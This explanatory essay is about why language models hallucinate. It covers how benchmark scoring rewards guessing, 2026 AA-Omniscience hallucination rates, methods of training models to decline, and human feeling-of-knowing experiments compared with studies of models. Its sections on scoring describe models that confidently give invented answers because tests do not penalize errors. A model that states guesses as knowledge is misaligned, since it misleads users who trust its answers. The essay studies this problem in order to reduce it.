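The scoring rule can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores higher, by 24 points to 22 per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores lower, at −201 to −56, and both models do worse than one that declined every question, which would score 0.

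Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, once used in the American SAT exam. They add that each question should state the penalty, and that the best-known benchmarks should adopt this rule instead of leaving it to special tests of hallucination. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026, they call tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations. Such tests would show whether a model declines to answer more often when the stated penalty is higher.

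### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for language models, though some readers have taken results like this bound to mean that it is. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it covers and decline everything else, without making an error. It would have a large δ, so the bound would not apply to it. The bound is about pretrained models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI's measurements showed for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

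Another difficulty is defining what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was correct. The 2025 paper allows any set of statements to count as errors, but assumes that the training text contains none of them. That assumption excludes misattributions that a model copies from its training text, such as the saying about insanity that people credit to Einstein. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text would only raise the error rate, so a lower bound on that rate still holds.

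The assumption that facts are random is harder to defend for many questions about famous people. A person's surname is a good clue to their father's surname, and a politician's career is a clue to their birthplace. Such clues let a model guess correctly more often than the theorem allows, but they also produce confident errors when they mislead, as with Obama and Chicago. Penalizing wrong answers does little to prevent these errors, because the penalty helps only as far as the model's confidence is accurate. A model that gives Chicago a probability of 0.8 will still answer when the threshold t is 0.75.

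The scoring argument is also a calculation about a test-taker who wants the highest score. It shows that guessing raises the expected score, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from benchmarks. Companies, including OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, choose which scores to pursue and how to train for them. The paper's answer is that a company whose model declines more will look worse on most leaderboards, which is a real disadvantage but doesn't force the company to train its model to guess.

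A model that can search has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Teaching a model to decline

Developers who teach a model to decline during post-training have to decide which questions should get a refusal. One way is to use names the model is unlikely to have seen, including made-up ones. Another is to ask the model questions with known answers and mark the ones it gets wrong. The first method marks unknown names and the second marks unknown facts. For many questions the result is the same, but not for all:

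| Question | Name familiar? | Fact stored? | Marked by name | Marked by fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthday | Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| The birthday of a made-up person | No | No | Decline | Decline |
| A forgotten paper by a famous researcher | Yes | No | Answer | Decline |
| The constellation of an obscure star | No | Yes | Decline | Answer |

Examples of the first kind may teach the model to decline when a name is unfamiliar and answer when it is familiar. This would directly produce the Karpathy error.

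Marking unknown facts might not stop a model from guessing. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 questions and marks the ones the model gets wrong as questions to decline. The model answers 1,000 correctly, all about familiar names. Of the 1,000 it gets wrong, 900 are about unfamiliar names and 100 about familiar ones. A model that learned only to decline questions about unfamiliar names would match 1,900 of the 2,000 examples, or 95%. To match the rest, it would need some internal sign of whether it had stored the particular fact, and researchers have found that sign much harder to detect than familiarity with a name.

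The indirect evidence is mixed. Haiku has features for known names, and Brzezinka could switch Gemma 4's refusals on and off by changing how familiar a name seemed. Both findings fit a rule about names. But Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about recent events, most of which mentioned a year, so it may have learned a rule about dates. And when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on associated errors, which by definition involve facts the model didn't know or didn't retrieve, it hardly learned to decline them. This suggests that better-chosen examples would not be enough.

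Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. Researchers could train two copies of one model on equal numbers of refusals, using questions about unfamiliar names for one copy and questions about missing facts on famous people for the other, then compare them on questions like the one about Karpathy. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should invent far more papers for famous researchers. If both invent equally many, the limit is probably in what the model can detect about its own memory. Companies could look for the answer in their own training data, which they seldom publish.

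Teaching a model the missing facts instead can increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which further training on facts new to a model first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One possible reason is that such training rewards the model for stating things it had not stored.

### AA-Omniscience in October and November 2026

At least one widely used ranking now penalizes guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes in its overall ranking a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models cannot search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination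 rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined everything would have come fourth.

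In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public. The new version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026).

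| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October | 4% |

A low rate can come at the cost of right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, ten points more than Argon, but it also guessed more often. Claude Opus 5.5 had a main score of 48, which together with its rate of 50% implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. These figures make it possible to calculate how the three models would rank under different penalties:

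| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first without a penalty but last when each wrong answer loses 3 points. The last column is a little unfair to Opus, because nobody told the models about the penalty, and Opus might have declined more often if told.

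According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. That is enough to discourage many guesses. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 wrongly, and declines 200, then guessing on one of the declined questions raises the index by about 0.0037 points if the answer is right and lowers it by 0.0125 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 77%. But AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the index, and a company may care more about the others.

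The scoring argument also can't fully explain the spread from 4% to 59%. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess, so the companies' own training decisions must matter a good deal. Rates can change quickly within one company. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. On the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

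None of these rates covers only famous subjects. Jackson and colleagues chose questions by professional field and avoided trivia. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke made from coal, and another for a 2020 court decision on contract law. PersonQA covers public figures, but OpenAI keeps its questions private. GPT-6.2 Astra might guess more than 59% of the time about celebrities if their familiar names make it less likely to decline, or less often if OpenAI has trained it to be careful about real people.

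## Experiments on the feeling of knowing in people

People often sense that they know a name or a fact before they can recall it, and sometimes they are mistaken. Psychologists call this sense the feeling of knowing and have studied what it is based on since the 1960s. Some argue that it comes from the familiarity of the question rather than from any trace of the answer. This resembles the explanation for why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Karpathy.

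### Predicting which answers one will recognize

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of the feeling of knowing in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to answer questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognize it, then took a multiple-choice test. For example, someone who can't recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia may still pick it from a list that includes Sydney and Melbourne. Hart found that people could predict fairly well which answers they would recognize. Many later studies have found that such predictions are better than chance but far from perfect.

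Hart concluded that memory has a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which lists files without opening them. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) similarly proposes that memory keeps addresses ("keys") separate from contents. A person who found the key would know that something was stored before retrieving its content. This would explain why people can say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it.

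But a fast judgment could also come from the question itself.

### Familiar numbers with a changed operation

Reder and Ritter used arithmetic problems to separate the two possibilities in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure. People saw addition and multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, some of them many times, so they learned some answers by heart. For each problem, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it, which was meant to be too little time to recall the answer before choosing. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they had chosen recall, or 20 seconds if they had chosen calculation. Correct recall earned far more than correct calculation.

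People usually chose well between recalling an answer and calculating it. This alone does not show whether they relied on the familiar numbers or the learned answer, because a problem seen often has both. The decisive test kept the numbers and changed the operation. Someone who has often seen 25 + 39 may have learned that the answer is 64, but that does not help with 25 × 39. If people chose by detecting a learned answer, they should have chosen to calculate the altered problems. Instead, they were as likely to choose recall for these problems as for the originals.

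One objection was that people might have mistaken 25 × 39 for the old problem, 25 + 39, and sensed its answer, 64. Schunn and colleagues therefore showed 25 students some problems that they seldom had to answer. On five of every seven presentations, the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen between recall and calculation, so a student could see such a problem 28 times but answer it only 8 times. If people sense an answer, they should choose recall for such a problem about as often as for one they have seen and answered 8 times, but if they rely on familiarity, they should choose it about as often as for one they have seen and answered 28 times. The students' choices followed familiarity with the problem, even when they had last seen it a day earlier.

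The scoring encouraged risky choices. A correct, timely recall earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, while a wrong answer lost no points. For someone who always calculated correctly, recall was worth trying whenever its chance of success was above 10%. But the scoring was the same for familiar and unfamiliar problems, so it cannot explain why people preferred recall for familiar ones.

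### Repeating the cue

Familiarity also influences the feeling of knowing in people who have already tried and failed to recall something. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later recall one word (the target) when shown the other (the cue). Some cues had already appeared in a task where people rated how pleasant words were. Seeing the cue in that task raised the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. When people produced the target themselves while learning, instead of just reading it, they recalled more but had no stronger feeling of knowing. The results of a third experiment, with general knowledge questions, were less clear, since showing people either the cue or the target raised the feeling.

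Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) used two lists of word pairs, one after the other. For example, if the first list contained "river – candle", the second might contain "river – button", which repeats the cue, or "garden – button", which does not. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that people who could not recall a target from the second list had a stronger feeling of knowing if its cue had also been in the first list. Seeing "river – candle" could not have taught them "button", and might have made it harder to recall. Repeating a target in both lists did not strengthen the feeling.

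Researchers call this the cue-familiarity account. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of the 1993 experiments, familiar cues also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. The cue may therefore have strengthened the feeling by bringing more to mind, not just by being familiar.

### How much comes to mind

In Koriat's rival accessibility account, people judge whether they know something by how much information comes to mind while they search, and how easily. Someone trying to remember a name may think of its first letter, its length and a few similar names. They cannot check these fragments directly, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones.

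Koriat had people study a meaningless string of letters, write down as many as they could remember, and estimate their chance of recognizing the whole string. The more letters they wrote, the higher their estimates, whether or not the letters were right. They also gave higher estimates when the letters came to mind faster.

If wrong letters count too, it may seem odd that the feeling is ever accurate. Koriat's explanation is that most of what comes to mind is correct. The evidence is a comparison of two gamma correlations:

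γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The measure γ is based on pairs of strings of which a person recognized only one. It equals (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the recognized string had the higher estimate and D is the number in which it had the lower one. In one experiment γ averaged 0.55, so the estimates put about 78% of these pairs in the right order, excluding ties. The number of letters the person had written, right or wrong, predicted recognition just as well (γ = 0.58). The accuracy of the estimates could therefore be explained without a monitor that had access to the stored string.

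### Yale University and "Swan Lake"

By this account, the feeling should mislead people when a question brings mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot give the example of asking Israelis which US state Yale University is in. None of them gave the right answer, Connecticut, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognized it. When another group was asked about the College of William and Mary, which is in Virginia, nobody gave an answer and the feeling of knowing was low.

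The possible answers are the same 50 states in both cases. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore combine the two accounts. A familiar name makes people start searching their memory, and the more they find, the stronger the feeling of knowing becomes. If the name is unfamiliar, they hardly search, so the number of possible answers they could have thought of has little effect on the feeling.

They tested this with 18 sets of four questions, such as these:

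| | Few names come to mind | Many names come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ballet | Who choreographed "Swan Lake"? | Who composed "Swan Lake"? |
| Unfamiliar ballet | Who choreographed "The Legend of Joseph"? | Who composed "The Legend of Joseph"? |

Forty students tried to answer questions and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% for large categories, such as composers, and 38% for small ones. As predicted, category size mattered much more when the subject was familiar. The pattern was the same in the eight sets of questions for which nobody recalled a right answer, which is hard to explain if the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor that detects stored answers.

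In another experiment, 60 students decided whether each question should count toward a bonus. Half decided at once, in 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait ten seconds. The students later chose between two answers, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong.

| Subject of the question | Wanted it to count, at once | Answered correctly | Wanted it to count, after 10 seconds | Answered correctly |
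|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 46% | 70% | 48% |
| Unfamiliar | 22% | 45% | 28% | 42% |

The students bet on familiar subjects at least two and a half times as often, but were not significantly more accurate about them. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so these bets lost points on average. The researchers deliberately chose very hard questions and offered the most popular wrong answer as the alternative. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity can mislead people, but not how often it does in everyday life.

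Koriat and Levy-Sadot expected the size of the category to have little effect on immediate decisions, but it had a clear effect. Two seconds may have been long enough for people to begin a search.

### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

People can also tell that they don't know something. Most would say at once that they don't know a film star's home phone number, but they might think for a while before saying they don't know whether a half-remembered city is the capital of its country. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) explain this difference by proposing that people first search their memory for anything relevant and quickly say "don't know" if they find nothing. If they find something, they have to examine it before they can conclude that it isn't enough to answer the question.

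Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite this research as support for cue familiarity. When people didn't know the answer to a question, making the question more familiar slowed their "don't know" responses and made them more likely to wrongly claim that they knew it.

The phone number example also shows a limit of the cue-familiarity account, since a famous name does not create a feeling of knowing for every fact about the person. The star's name is familiar, yet nobody is tempted to answer, perhaps because people realize they would never have learned the number or because the question brings no numbers to mind.

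### Claiming to know invented terms

Confidence in one's knowledge of a whole field can have a similar effect. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and of specific financial terms, some of them invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who rated their financial knowledge highly claimed to know more of the invented terms, regardless of how much they knew about finance. In other subjects, such as biology, similar claims depended on how people rated their knowledge of that subject. Warning people that some terms were invented did not remove the relationship.

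These results are correlations, but another experiment tested causation by giving some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. According to *Overclaiming* (2015), a blog post with the study's abstract, those who took the easy quiz were more likely to claim to know places that do not exist.

People in these studies claimed to recognize a term but did not have to say what it meant, so the experiments show false recognition rather than invented facts.

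### Predictions for a famous name with a missing fact

The accounts of human memory make different predictions about a model that recognizes a name but has not stored the requested fact:

| Account | Basis of the feeling | Similar result in models | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitor | Whether the answer is stored | A probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above the wrong makers of the B58 | Decline |
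| Cue familiarity | Whether the question's terms are familiar | Known-entity features in Haiku | Answer, whatever the fact |
| Accessibility | How much comes to mind, right or wrong | Chicago as Obama's birthplace | Answer if the question suggests plausible answers |
| Combined | Familiarity first, then how much comes to mind | The ImageNet paper credited to Karpathy | Answer most often if the name is familiar and plausible answers are plentiful |

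The Karpathy error is evidence against the idea that a monitor controls whether Haiku answers, unless the model had stored one of his papers and failed to retrieve it. The error doesn't help us choose among the other accounts, because his name was familiar and many deep learning titles were available.

When researchers strengthened Haiku's familiarity features, it named random sports for Michael Batkin. These answers are more informative because Haiku had no information about him. They resemble the choice to recall 25 × 39, and suggest that a familiarity signal can be enough to make a model answer, at least when the signal is artificially strong.

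The kind of question also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues found that models invented answers about made-up subjects much more often for some kinds of question than for others. Name familiarity can't explain the difference, since none of the names belonged to anything real. The result would fit the accessibility account if the kinds of question that drew more invented answers also make more plausible answers accessible to the model, but nobody has measured that.

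Researchers could adapt the "Swan Lake" design to test this in models. They could ask about famous and obscure scientists, with some questions about things that have many plausible answers (a paper) and others about things that have few (a childhood pet), and keep only the questions that the model cannot answer. If refusals depended only on the scientist's fame, that would support cue familiarity. If the kind of question also mattered, mainly for famous scientists, that would support the combined account.

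None of these accounts explains the answers about Polish athletes from the Bielik models, which almost never declined.

### Comparing models with people directly

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested Koriat's idea on a model. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether it could answer a question correctly, and calculated

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

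where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two replies. They also had the model answer each trivia question 16 times, and found 1,149 questions for which every answer was wrong. Where fewer than about a fifth of the answers agreed, J averaged 0.41. Where more than four fifths agreed, it averaged 0.81. The model was therefore most confident when the same wrong answer kept coming up, much as Koriat's account would predict. The overall correlation was modest (0.24), and only 31 questions were in the group with the most agreement.

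Fu and colleagues then placed short texts before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

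Incorrect related sentences produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. Wrong letters affected people similarly, except that people had produced the letters from memory. Unrelated words lowered J sharply without reducing accuracy, so J also responds to things that have little to do with knowledge. Fu and colleagues caution that they did not run the same tests on an untrained version, so they cannot tell whether their training created this sensitivity.

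In another experiment, researchers taught seven models new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but in six of them J became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC of J fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which is almost chance. Schwartz and Metcalfe had found something similar in people, whose recall improved while their feeling of knowing did not change. A monitor with direct access to stored answers should have detected the new facts.

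*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured models' ratings of their own knowledge before and after they answered. Hallucinated answers had the highest ratings, 0.837 beforehand and 0.758 afterward, and reasoning failures had the lowest. The high rating beforehand suggests that the models were confident before they invented anything. The result doesn't show whether a famous name caused this confidence, and the comparison depends on how the researchers sorted the errors.

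There is also some evidence that models have stored some answers they fail to produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of either the right answer or a wrong one, such as the beginning of "Paris" or "London" for an Olympic host city. Both kinds of hint changed the models' answers at similar rates, but the models continued the right one more confidently. Choosing the more confident continuation recovered between a third and two thirds of the improvement that the correct hint alone gave. However, someone had to supply the first tokens to reveal this stored knowledge.

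Calderon and colleagues found that when their models could not recall the right answer to a reversed question, they could often recognize it in a multiple-choice test. The researchers also liken this to the feeling of knowing, but do not claim that models and people use the same process.

### Longer searches and unanswered questions

People's feeling of knowing influences how long they search their memory. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes research in which people searched longer before giving up on items they were more likely to recall. A language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, but it can write out some reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues compare this reasoning with the effort people make when a word is on the tip of their tongue. More reasoning also improved the judgments that Fu and colleagues measured. On 440 mathematics problems,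 the AUROC of J rose from 0.60 with only the question to 0.91 with the full reasoning. Mathematics may be a favorable case because a wrong solution can show signs of error, which an invented book title may not.

People also seem better than models at adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they have done. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models had difficulty doing this, while researchers did not observe the same difficulty in people. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) concludes that people and models can look alike in judging their own knowledge but still differ in many ways.

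A more important difference for invented facts is that a person can feel sure of knowing a name and still say that it won't come to mind. Psychologists usually measure the feeling with a rating or a bet, separately from the answer. In the first "Swan Lake" experiment, students answered only 12% of the questions and left the rest blank, even when they thought they might recognize the answer. Haiku showed no such intermediate state in the Karpathy example. The human experiments therefore do more to explain a mistaken sense of knowing than the invention that follows it, although the wrong answers about Yale show that people sometimes invent answers too.

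Experimenters could separate the two in models by applying Hart's procedure to the Karpathy question. They would ask Haiku how likely it is to recognize one of Karpathy's papers, then have it choose from four titles, and repeat this for many researchers whose papers it cannot name. If its estimates rose with a researcher's fame but its choices did not become more accurate, its judgment would resemble the students' bets on familiar subjects. If it usually chose correctly when its estimates were high, its sense of knowing would be accurate, and the invented titles would come from a failure to retrieve papers it had stored.
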